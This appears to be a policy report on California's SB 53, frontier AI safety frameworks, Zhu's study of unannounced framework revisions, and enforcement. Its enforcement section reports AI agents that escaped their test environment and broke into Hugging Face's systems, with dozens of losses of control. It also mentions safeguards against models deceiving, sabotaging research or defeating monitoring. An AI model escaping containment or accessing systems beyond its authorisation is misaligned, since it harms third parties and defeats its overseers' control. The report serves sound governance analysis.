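Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 while it was still a bill. When the company published its compliance framework that December, it said the framework would cover SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and describe what the company thought best practice should be, even where that exceeded or differed from the law. Keeping the two documents separate has some merit, because best practice in AI safety changes quickly and a company may set itself more ambitious goals if missing one does not break the law.

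Critics saw the second document as a way to lower the company's obligations. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objected in October 2026 that Anthropic was the first company to create a weaker alternative to its own policy, one with no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin's complaint is partly about SB 53 itself, since a framework with no limits on internal use could still comply with it.

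Two months after Anthropic separated the documents, it removed the best-known promise from the voluntary one. Its first policy, in September 2023, had committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety procedures. It began to loosen this commitment in October 2024 by allowing itself interim measures if it could not put the required safeguards in place immediately. The May 2025 version still barred it from training models above a certain capability until it had the security those models required.

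Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment. The policy now requires a delay only if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then hold back for as long as necessary to show that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

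Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would not make the world safer if its competitors carried on, and that it wanted difficult but realistic commitments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had already added provisions for taking competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. Such clauses reduce the disadvantage of being the only careful company. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could also let standards fall across the industry, since each company can cite the others' conduct to justify its own.

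In his two-part review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that people had relied on the old promise and that breaking it would make future agreements between companies and governments harder. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to act on the promise. In the second part, he described the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because the company could change it at any time. The research centre GovAI was more sympathetic. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping promises the company would not follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

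SB 53 was in force by then but did not govern the change, because the pause commitment was in Anthropic's voluntary policy. In December, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that companies couldn't quietly abandon their safety practices. Anthropic dropped the commitment openly and explained why, but SB 53 did not require it to. If the commitment had been in the compliance framework, the company could still have removed it, provided it published the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It would have risked a penalty only if it broke the commitment while it was still in the framework.

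Anthropic's next actions complicate the criticism. It had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but kept them from general release until June, when stronger safeguards against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime it gave a limited group of partners access for defensive work. Amodei cited this as a costly decision in favour of safety, and it shows that a company can hold back a model without a binding promise to do so. But by his account Anthropic had a lead of several months, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do with a competitor close behind, the situation the new policy no longer covers.

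### How assessors scored the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI carried out the most detailed assessment of company frameworks. They gave twelve developers' frameworks a percentage score on each of 65 criteria. For each score, they quoted the relevant text, explained their reasoning and suggested an improvement. They then weighted the criteria to produce an overall score and scores for four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process.

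Overall scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best practice found in any of the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median developer scored 20%. Companies could close much of this gap without new science, because other industries already have well-tested ways of dividing responsibility for risk. The combined best practices would score only 39% on risk analysis, perhaps because methods for frontier AI are still developing.

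The most common gaps were these:

- **Unknown risks.** Most developers scored near zero on looking for dangers outside familiar categories such as weapons and cyberattacks.
- **Risk tolerance.** Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them.
- **Loss of control.** Developers mostly described research they hoped to do, and gave few specific safeguards.
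- **Independent checks.** The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and seven of the twelve developers scored 0% on internal audits.

The scores are low, but the scale is demanding. Stelling and colleagues adapted their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. One member of the team, Siméon Campos, had led the work that proposed the underlying standard. The team scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, not its quality or whether the company kept it, so a careful developer with a short document could score worse than a careless one with a long document.

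A company's framework could have most of the gaps that lead to a low score and still comply with SB 53, which does not require a stated probability of disaster, a chief risk officer or an internal audit.

The scores are also going out of date. Six of the twelve developers have published a new version of their framework since the assessment: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Zhu traced the changes but did not rate the quality of the new versions.

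### What changed after January 2026

One way to estimate the effect of SB 53 is to compare what developers published before and after the law came into force on January 1, 2026. California keeps no register of large frontier developers, so it is uncertain which companies the law covers. The table includes the eight developers in Zhu's collection most likely to meet the law's thresholds for revenue and computing power, now or soon. The last column gives Zhu's count of the commitments that each company weakened, strengthened or added in its main 2026 revision. The weakened group includes commitments that the company removed or moved to another document.

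| Developer | First public framework | Published or changed since January 1, 2026 | Weaker / stronger / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 to 3.4; three updates to its compliance framework | 56 / 4 / 26 (version 3.0) |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Separate compliance framework | Not counted |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 6 / 10 / 11 |
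| Meta | February 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 11 / 13 / 57 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Revised Frontier Governance Framework | 9 / 4 / 8 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Revised Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 24 / 10 / 10 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | None in Zhu's collection | |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | None in Zhu's collection | |

All eight developers had a public framework before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Five first published theirs in February 2025, the deadline that companies had accepted at the Seoul summit. The voluntary commitments therefore better explain why these frameworks exist than SB 53 does. However, Zhu's collection covers only developers that had published frameworks after that summit, so it would miss a company that wrote its first one because of the law.

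Six of the eight published or changed a framework after January 1. Counting only changes after that date probably understates the law's influence, because companies can prepare in advance. Anthropic published its compliance framework 13 days before the law took effect. On December 30, 2025, two days before the law took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", a title that matches the statute's term.

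Meta's revisions mostly added commitments, while Anthropic and xAI weakened many more commitments than they strengthened. The counts are approximate and don't measure how important each commitment was. Zhu coded the texts with help from Claude, an AI model, and no other person coded them independently. Even so, the companies differ enough to cast doubt on any claim that the mandate made frameworks generally stricter or generally weaker.

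The collection offers only a poor comparison group for separating the law's effect from other causes. The other four developers, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver, probably fall outside SB 53 because of their revenue or the size of their models, and only Naver revised its framework in 2026. Companies likely to be covered revised theirs at a higher rate, six of eight against one of four, as one would expect if the law prompted revisions. But those six companies also build more capable models, which gives them other reasons to revise. Several were also preparing for the EU's code, and xAI's June 2026 text uses the European term "systemic risk".

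The wording of companies' frameworks is better evidence of the law's influence than the number of frameworks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's compliance frameworks both promise to publish reasons for material changes within 30 days, which is SB 53's deadline. Microsoft's 2025 framework committed it to discuss possible improvements every six months. In February 2026, Microsoft reduced this to at least every twelve months, the minimum in both SB 53 and the EU's code, and explained in its change log that it was aligning with "regulatory obligations".

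## What happens when a developer changes its plan

SB 53 lets a large frontier developer rewrite its safety plan at any time. The procedure is the same whether the developer tightens the plan as it learns more or loosens it as competition grows.

### The steps of a revision

Suppose Alder AI, the invented developer from the calendar above, has promised in its plan that outside experts will test every new model for biological risks. It now wants to change "will" to "may". The California Legislature covered revisions in two sentences of SB 53, one on the yearly review and one on material modifications. Under them, the change goes like this:

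1. Alder adopts the new wording. From then on it has to comply with the new text and not the old one.
2. Alder decides whether the change is a "material modification".
3. If it is, Alder has 30 days to publish the modified plan with a justification.
4. If it isn't, Alder owes the public no explanation.

The outcome depends on the second step, whether the change is "material", and the statute does not define that term. Alder's change would probably count, since it removes a firm promise. It is harder to judge cases where a developer drops one test out of twelve, or makes ten small edits that together loosen the plan. The statute refers to a modification of the framework, so a company's lawyers could argue that a change to a single commitment is too small to be material. The developer makes this judgement first and does not have to publish it. The attorney general could dispute it later, but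 would have to notice the change.

The justification also need not be detailed. SB 53 does not require Alder to quote the old wording or identify the passages it changed. A paragraph saying that Alder has made its testing provisions more flexible based on experience might be enough. The ban on misleading statements covers that paragraph, but such a vague claim would be hard to prove false.

### How Zhu measured unannounced changes

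In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear reason. The team noted that without change logs, outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

In *Silent Revision* (September 2026), Zhu set out to measure how much companies leave unmentioned when they revise their frameworks. The study covers 43 framework files from twelve developers, nine related documents and any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Seven developers had released more than one version, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu compared twelve of these pairs commitment by commitment. Five of the other seven were Anthropic revisions that came with a *redline*, a marked-up copy showing every insertion and deletion.

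Companies replaced some of the 43 files without changing the version number. Most of these replacements fixed typos or links, but one changed the substance. By late March 2025, Meta had narrowed version 1.1 of its framework, which had covered models that match or exceed the current frontier, to cover only models that exceed it. It had also changed the condition for withholding a release.

Zhu counted statements of what the company must, will, aims to or may do as commitments, and descriptions of current practice as firm commitments. The twelve pairs yielded 710 entries, including commitments that first appear in the later version. Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added each one, or moved it to another document. A change that both strengthened and weakened a commitment counted as weakening.

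A change was material if it altered at least one of the following:

- the commitment's scope
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who carries it out
- how binding it is
- what the company discloses
- what the company must do in response to a result

Material changes include replacing "will" with "may" and dropping an item from a list that begins with "including". Rewording a promise at the same strength or dropping an item from a list of examples is not material.

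For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. There were three possible answers where a company had published an explanation:

- **Announced.** Meta's change log stated that the company had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.
- **Partially announced.** When Microsoft moved its framework discussions from every six months to every twelve, its change log mentioned "adjusting" the schedule but not that the discussions would become rarer.
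- **Silent.** OpenAI's first framework promised to keep giving researchers and governments access to models for testing. The second has only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve entries in its change log mentions the difference.

Let *M* be the number of material changes in a revision, *S* the number that are silent and *P* the number that the company partially announced. The *silent revision rate* has two forms:

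strict rate = (*S* + *P*) ÷ *M*

lenient rate = *S* ÷ *M*

The strict rate treats a vague mention as no mention, while the lenient rate gives the company credit for it.

### The formula applied to one revision

Anthropic replaced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.1 on April 2, 2026. Zhu traced 61 commitments across the two texts and found that 56 had not materially changed, four had become weaker and one was new. Anthropic published a redline that marks all five material changes.

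Zhu then set the redline aside to see how much a reader would learn from Anthropic's two written explanations, a changelog in the policy and an entry on its website. They identify three of the five changes. The other two are these:

- **Internal feedback.** In version 3.0, Anthropic promised that "separate internal reviewers" would comment on each Risk Report. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company promises only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback". The changelog lists the use of internal feedback as a topic but gives no direction, so the change is partially announced.
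- **Coverage of internal models.** Version 3.0 required a Risk Report to cover an internal model whose risks significantly exceeded those of Anthropic's public models. In version 3.1, the comparison is with models that an earlier Risk Report covered. If an earlier report covered a risky internal model, a second model of equal risk could now stay out of the next one, unless Anthropic used it for large-scale autonomous research. Neither explanation mentions this, so the change is silent.

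With *M* = 5, *S* = 1 and *P* = 1, the strict rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 5, or 40%, and the lenient rate is 1 ÷ 5, or 20%. Both rates exclude the 56 unchanged commitments.

On its website, Anthropic described the revision as two minor updates and some smaller edits for style and clarity. That description is fair for most of the revision, but whether a report's reviewers are separate from its authors is a substantive matter. The policy also commits Anthropic to recording the differences between versions in the changelog, but this time only the redline showed all of them.

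### What the study found

The table shows the eight revisions that Zhu traced and for which the company had published an explanation.

| Revision | Form and length of explanation | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | List, 4,710 words | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, first to second version (April 2025) | List, 1,971 words | 42 | 57% | 24% |
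| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | Prose, 863 words | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, first to second version (February 2026) | List, 291 words | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | Prose, 14,274 words | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | List, 1,353 words | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | List, 358 words | 27 | 48% | 11% |
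| Naver, first to second version (July 2026) | Prose, 2,139 words | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Of the 392 material changes in these revisions, 252 (64%) were silent under the strict rule and 118 (30%) under the lenient one. The two counts differ by 134 changes, about a third of the total, in which the company named a general topic but left readers to find the change themselves.

Longer explanations were not reliably more complete. Google DeepMind identified a larger share of its changes in 358 words in April 2026 than Anthropic did in 14,274 words two months earlier. Lists did slightly better than prose, with a strict rate of 61% against 70%, but with only eight revisions the gap could easily be due to chance.

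xAI made the other four traced revisions, and Zhu found no explanation for any of them. The latest, in June 2026, matters most for SB 53 because the document's title suggests it is xAI's legally required plan. If SB 53 covers xAI and the company did not publish a justification that Zhu missed, xAI appears to have broken the 30-day rule.

Zhu also found that most changes to existing commitments loosened them. Across all twelve pairs, 230 of 306 such changes (75%) weakened or removed a commitment or moved it to another document. Under the strict rule, companies made 70% of weakenings silently, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

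Zhu considers two explanations for this difference. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the *Challenger* disaster, which showed how specialisation prevents any one person in an organisation from seeing all its small deviations. Similarly, people who write a change log may record the themes they had in mind and miss individual promises. That would explain why change logs are incomplete, but not why weakenings are harder to spot. The second explanation is that organisations tend to display what reflects well on them. Zhu thinks this fits better, but does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything.

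### How much weight the numbers can bear

The 75% figure does not mean that frameworks became 75% weaker, or even weaker overall. It leaves out 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the weakened share to about 48%. The method also makes weakening easier to find than strengthening. It treats a description of current practice as the strongest kind of commitment, so a later change in how binding it is can only count as weakening. The rule for mixed changes also raises the weakened share, though leaving those changes out lowers it only to 70%.

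The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is less certain than it looks from the headline figures. It appears in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those had only two or four strengthenings. A standard test gives about a 2% chance of a gap this large arising by luck, but it treats every change as independent, and changes made in the same revision are not. Under the lenient rule the gap nearly disappears, with 33% of weakenings counted as silent against 30% of strengthenings, because companies mentioned the two about equally often but described weakenings more vaguely.

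Claude models did the coding and only Zhu checked it, which is a greater concern for some results than for others. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 entries and agreed closely on which changes were material and whether they weakened a commitment, but much less on whether the company had announced a change. Agreement on that last question was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667.

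The lenient rate is especially sensitive to that judgement. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed entries and moved many from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The estimate that companies failed to clearly identify about two-thirds of changes is therefore fairly reliable, but the estimate that they failed to mention three in ten at all is much less reliable.

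The results also depend on whether one counts commitments or sections. A company that rewrites one section and says so may have changed six commitments in it, and Zhu's main method can count several of those changes as silent. When Zhu counted changed sections instead, and treated a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The higher figures are more useful for judging whether a particular promise survived, and the lower ones for deciding which parts of a document to reread.

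Finally, the sample is small. Anthropic's two revisions account for 42% of the changes that came with an explanation, and the study has no comparison with other kinds of regulated document. The study also provides little evidence about the effect of SB 53. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% for the five afterwards. Zhu presents this as a sign that the duty to justify changes did not reduce silence, but Anthropic's version 3.0 is a voluntary policy outside that duty, and Naver is probably too small for the law to cover.

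### When a weaker promise is a reasonable correction

A company may weaken a commitment because the original was a mistake. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models at least every three months. In October 2024, it admitted finishing its latest round three days late and extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter deadline had pushed teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Zhu's method would count a longer interval as weakening, but fewer and better tests might well make the models safer.

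Stelling and colleagues allow for this possibility, and add that a company may change what it publishes without changing what it does. In either case the company should still announce the change, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell a sound correction from a retreat from its commitments. Anthropic's change to the testing interval is easy to defend because the company identified it and gave a reason that outsiders can assess.

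### Why Zhu proposes a list of changes

SB 53 requires a developer to justify changes to its plan but not to list them. A company could give an honest reason for the general direction of a rewrite and leave dozens of individual changes unmentioned. Anthropic did this with version 3.0 of its plan. It explained at length why it had given up its unilateral pause commitment, but 58 of the 86 material changes counted as unmentioned under the strict rule. One of those 58 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

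Zhu therefore proposes that the law require developers to list each material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The main objection is that anyone with both versions can compare them by computer in seconds. That works well for small revisions such as version 3.1, whose redline contains only 15 edits, six of them editorial. But when a company rewrites the whole document, as Anthropic did for version 3.0, almost every line is different and the comparison is of little help. Anthropic published no redline for that revision, where a list would have been most useful.

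Zhu's suggestion that a redline would satisfy the duty automatically does not quite fit the proposal, because a redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones. In Zhu's own test, no text from Anthropic gave the direction of two of the five changes in version 3.1. A company could also hide a serious change among hundreds of marked edits. Requiring both a list of changes and a redline would be safer, since the list would direct readers to the important changes and the redline would show anything missing from the list.

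The study offers only modest statistical support for lists. Companies that published more separate items tended to have lower strict rates (a correlation of −0.58 across eight revisions). But larger revisions also tend to have longer lists, and when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation shrank to −0.13. The better argument for lists is that they give the attorney general something definite to check, and a company that left out a major weakening could face a claim that its list was misleading. The company would still have to decide which changes were material, so lawmakers would need to define the term, and Zhu's six criteria would be a reasonable start.

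### Earlier plans that the public can no longer read

Readers need the old text to check a list of changes or compare versions themselves. The earlier versions of Anthropic's legally required plan, the Frontier Compliance Framework, are apparently no longer available to them. Anthropic issued four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected the documents, Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosts the framework, and Zhu could not retrieve them.

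The current version includes a changelog, which SB 53 does not require. According to its March 2026 entry, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four of the plan's categories to align them better with its "evolving threat models and capability assessments". Those tiers sort models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Readers cannot tell from the entry whether a model now reaches a given tier sooner or later than before, and they cannot find out without the earlier text.

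The section of SB 53 on safety plans requires a developer to publish its modified plan, but not to keep the previous one online. The section's five-year retention rule covers only the full text of redacted documents, which the developer does not have to make public.

Anthropic's website offers every version of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy back to 2023, and the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, also voluntary, links to an archive of all its earlier goals. The public can therefore trace changes to these documents more easily than changes to the plan the law requires. The reason may simply be that a portal was set up to show only current files. Lawmakers could fix this by requiring developers to keep every version of the legally required plan online, which would cost almost nothing and would help outsiders even without a duty to list changes.

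## How compliance is checked and punished

California has no inspectors for frontier AI, and no official approves a safety plan before it takes effect. The advocacy group ARI (2025) objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. That is mostly accurate for breaches of a plan, although the state also receives some information in confidence. Illinois will add independent audits in 2028.

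### Who sees what

| Check | Who sees what | What can set off action |
|---|---|---|
| Public reading | Anyone can read the plan and the transparency reports, apart from redactions | A reader complains and the attorney general takes it up |
| Incident reports | State offices see the report; the public sees only combined, anonymized information | The developer concludes that an event meets the legal definition |
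| Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | California's Office of Emergency Services (and its counterparts in New York and Illinois) | The summaries arrive on a schedule, but the law prescribes no response to them |
| Whistleblowers | Officials or managers learn what an employee tells them | An employee decides to speak |
| Civil suits | The attorney general sees what subpoenas and court discovery produce | The attorney general decides to investigate |
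| Independent audits (Illinois, from 2028) | An auditor examines compliance; the public gets a summary and a redacted report | The yearly deadline |

Members of the public can spot a breach when a company has published both its commitment and the evidence of breaking it. For example, they may notice that the company released a model without a safeguard listed in its plan. But nobody outside the company can tell whether staff ran the tests properly, or whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing. Someone who finds a breach can only complain to the attorney general, who has no duty to respond.

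Incident reports give officials information that the public lacks, but the legal definition is so narrow that a serious near miss can go unreported. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on how to implement SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude that California will need to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. They also list how to sort that information as it arrives among the state's early choices.

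The quarterly summaries are California officials' only regular view of the risks from models that a company uses internally. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online explainer, says this duty suddenly makes the Office of Emergency Services an important governing body for frontier AI. The office's powers are modest, though. If a summary shows that an internal model can probably defeat the company's monitoring, SB 53 doesn't let the office order the company to stop using the model, and only the attorney general can sue.

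Interpreting such a summary also takes expertise that few people have, and companies compete for those who do. Of the thirteen people who wrote *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped lead Governor Newsom's expert report, has gone to Anthropic. The attorney general's office has tried to build its own expertise. In November 2025, Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* reported that the office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

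Whistleblowers can reveal problems that documents don't show, but SB 53's special protection covers few of them. According to Luskin (2025), *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It leaves out contractors, consultants, external auditors and the rest of the staff. A network engineer might be the first to notice that a model under test has reached the internet, yet not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but what the engineer saw may be dangerous without being illegal.

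### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, the second month SB 53 was in force, a watchdog group called The Midas Project checked OpenAI's conduct against the company's public Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the framework's High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework requires at that level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

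The disputed clause requires special safeguards to keep models with high cybersecurity risk from misbehaving, for example by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project argued that reaching the High risk level was enough to trigger this requirement. OpenAI replied that the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

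OpenAI complied with its framework only if its reading of the clause is right and the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company said the model had not demonstrated such autonomy on proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed the result, but it admitted having no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disputed that the clause was ambiguous.

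Good faith would be of limited help to OpenAI, because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow its plan. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by rewriting the clause before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

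The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Ten months later, no lawsuit or ruling on the complaint is publicly known. The California Department of Justice's summary of its AI work in an October 2026 press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, mentions neither the complaint nor SB 53. The office may have investigated and found nothing, or may still be investigating. Either way, developers still don't know how a court would read an ambiguous promise.

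The same complaint would be harder to make today, because OpenAI has had a separate, vaguer compliance document since May. If a later release had a similar gap, the broken promise would be in a voluntary document, so a critic would probably have to argue that OpenAI had misled the public.

### The Hugging Face incident and California's lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks by unsupervised models only if they could cause mass casualties or vast damage, and no one died or was injured at Hugging Face. OpenAI did report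 the incident to the European Commission's AI Office, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*.

Attorney General Rob Bonta used his general powers instead. He announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI at the end of the month with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

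Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. By his account, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint said OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents by the time of the filing. Bonta's office therefore learned of roughly three times as many incidents as OpenAI had made public, though the larger figure counts losses of control that OpenAI itself identified, not all of which were necessarily attacks on outsiders.

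Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages, according to the complaint, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling. It said it had briefed his office several times and had found no other incident as severe, according to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026). The company also objected that the state had singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

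**Whether the suit relies on SB 53.** The complaint has two counts, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and covers the alleged misleading statements and the agents' unauthorized access to other people's systems. The second is public nuisance, a doctrine about harm to a whole community. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

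Neither count is brought under SB 53, and the state doesn't seek that law's penalties. SB 53 could still be relevant, because a breach of another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But accounts of the complaint by NPR, IBTimes UK, Lecher (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, and the Associated Press (2026) in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* mention no alleged breach of SB 53.

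The choice fits how SB 53 works. To win on the plan itself, the state would have to identify a promise that OpenAI broke, and the company's compliance document contains few definite promises. To win under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, it would have to connect the statements to catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The Unfair Competition Law does not require that connection. Public nuisance law also lets a judge weigh the harm from the company's conduct against its benefits, a judgment the legislature left to developers when it chose to require plans.

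The remedies also differ. SB 53's penalty clause provides for fines, while Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If a court ordered them, it would be telling one company which safety measures to use, after the incident had happened. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could also bring out a fuller account of what happened during discovery, when each side must hand over evidence. Myrow added that a settlement before trial could prevent this.

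A plan mandate may still help in such a case, because the state can compare every document a developer has to publish with the developer's conduct. But Bonta drew partly on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily, and he would have had less evidence against a company that found similar problems and kept quiet. A clear duty to report such incidents would reduce the advantage of keeping quiet. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that OpenAI has since asked the state to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and evaluation.

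Fifteen states outside the three with safety-plan laws have acted over the same incident. The group, which includes Pennsylvania, Texas and Florida, wrote to OpenAI demanding that it preserve its records, protect employees who report harm, and stop the testing until it could show that the testing was safe. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, cites possible violations of consumer protection and data privacy laws. Such laws give attorneys general some leverage over AI developers whether or not a plan mandate survives, though usually only after something has gone wrong.

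### What the fines amount to

The table compares the maximum fines in New York and Illinois, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, with the annual revenue of three hypothetical companies. The second company is Alder AI from the calendar above.

| Annual revenue | $1 million fine | Time to earn $1 million | $3 million fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million (the threshold) | 0.2% of revenue | 17.5 hours | 0.6% of revenue |
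| $650 million (Alder) | 0.15% | 13.5 hours | 0.46% |
| $20 billion | 0.005% | 26 minutes | 0.015% |

A developer deciding whether to keep a costly promise would compare the fine for breaking it with the gain. Suppose Alder expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10%, or $65 million a year. In its plan, Alder promised to run a test that would delay the release by a week and lose it about $1.25 million in revenue. California's maximum fine for skipping the test is less than that, so the fine would not deter Alder even if it were certain to be caught.

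From 2028 all three states could punish the same breach, for a total of $3 million if each treats it as one first violation. Alder would then expect to lose money by skipping the test if it put the chance of paying the full amount above about 42% ($1.25 million ÷ $3 million). For the company with $20 billion in revenue, a week's delay would cost about $38 million under the same assumptions, so a $3 million penalty would not be a sufficient deterrent even if detection were certain.

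Besides a fine, a lawsuit brings publicity and legal fees and can damage the trust of customers and investors. A company may care more about these effects, which put much larger sums at stake. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. A fine of $1 million is about 0.0005% of that half. The fine itself could also grow if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation. A New York bill now proposes $1 million a day, and at that rate a 30-day breach would cost Alder $30 million, or 4.6% of its revenue.

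The fines in the Hugging Face case are even smaller per violation, at $2,500 sought by Bonta from each defendant, or 1/400 of SB 53's maximum. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The court could also count violations another way, such as by the number of misleading statements. Under any such count, orders for OpenAI to change how it tests its models and give up profits could easily matter more to the company than the fines.

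### Checking that a company followed its plan, and judging whether the plan is good

Illinois's audits will let an auditor examine whether a company did what it promised in its internal work, which is one of the things the public can't check by reading what the company publishes. The audits won't establish that the promises were adequate.

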